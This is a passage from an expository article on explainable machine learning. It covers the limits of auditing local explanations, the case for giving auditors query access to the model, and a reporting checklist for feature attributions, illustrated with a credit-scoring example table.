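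The regions cannot always be made larger without losing accuracy. In one example, the data lie on three concentric spheres in d dimensions, with one class on the middle sphere and the other on the inner and outer spheres. For a point on the outer sphere, any explanation that uses a ball and a straight boundary either gets at least a sixth of its region wrong or covers at most 3^(1 − d) of the data, which is 1 case in 19,683 when d = 10. This is because a ball large enough to cover more of the data includes parts of several curved surfaces that no straight boundary can separate.

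Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that groups of users can never audit explanations, which goes somewhat further than the theorem. The theorem is a worst-case result over classifiers and explainers, and λ depends on the single smallest region. They themselves say that explanations with large regions can be audited on tabular data with few features.

They see access to the model as the only way forward. An auditor who could query f at 400 points inside a region could estimate the explanation's local loss with a standard error of at most 0.025, however small the region was. But the points should resemble real cases, and a region that holds one applicant in a million contains hardly any. The auditor would have to make some up, and the main objection to removal tests would then apply here too. Even a low loss wouldn't prove that the explanation names the feature the model uses, because when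 two features are copies of each other, an explanation can name the harmless one and still match every decision.

### What to report in the meantime

Without an agreed loss, authors can at least give readers enough information to judge an explanation for their own purposes. In July 2026, Sarpong and Commey proposed a ten-item checklist for studies that use attributions. It covers the model and the exact output explained, what counts as a feature, the baseline, the rule for absent features or perturbations, the path or sampling method, the explainer's mathematical properties, the number of samples with seeds and uncertainty, a randomisation check, at least one test of correctness and one of stability, and the known weaknesses that apply.

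They fill it in for an imaginary credit model with 14 features, explained by a version of SHAP for decision trees. The example is short and useful, but it shows that a completed checklist can still leave problems. They state that there is no sampling error because the computation is exact. But the computation uses 1,000 reference rows, and if those are a random sample, another draw would give somewhat different attributions. They report an infidelity of 0.012 under random noise, but that test treats attributions as slopes, and Shapley values are not slopes. They give no measure of stability, although the checklist includes one.

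The checklist also omits the number of settings the authors tried. Without it, readers can't tell whether a result is typical or the best of 20. The table adds this item and shows what a short report might look like for the applicant with 4 years of history and 3 missed payments. The standard error is made up.

| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | Missed payments account for more of the gap in log-odds between this applicant and those who just passed than short credit history does. |
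| Neighbourhood | None. The claim compares the applicant with a reference and does not describe similar applicants. |
| Baseline | A random sample of applicants at or just above the passing score, averaging 6 years of history and 1 missed payment. |
| Settings tried | Three baselines. Missed payments came first with this one, and short history came first with the other two. |
| Standard error | 0.1 for the difference of 1.0 between the two contributions, from redrawing the sample. |
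| Test of the claim | Changing missed payments to 1 lowers the log-odds by 2.0. Changing the history to 6 years lowers them by 1.0. |
| Test with other assumptions | In the model's formula, the weights multiplied by the differences from the baseline also give 2.0 and 1.0. |

For LIME, the neighbourhood entry would give the kernel width, the number of bins, and the kernel widths at which an important coefficient changes sign. For a black box, the last row would need a different test, such as a randomisation check, because nobody could read the contributions from a formula.

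When two explainers disagree, Sarpong and Commey suggest three checks, in order. The first is whether both explain the same output in terms of the same features, the second is whether they share a baseline and a rule for absent features, and the third is how far each explainer's result is from the one it gives with many more samples. Only a disagreement that remains after all three checks is a real conflict between the methods. In the credit example, the second check would account for the conflict between missed payments and short history, because the baselines differ.
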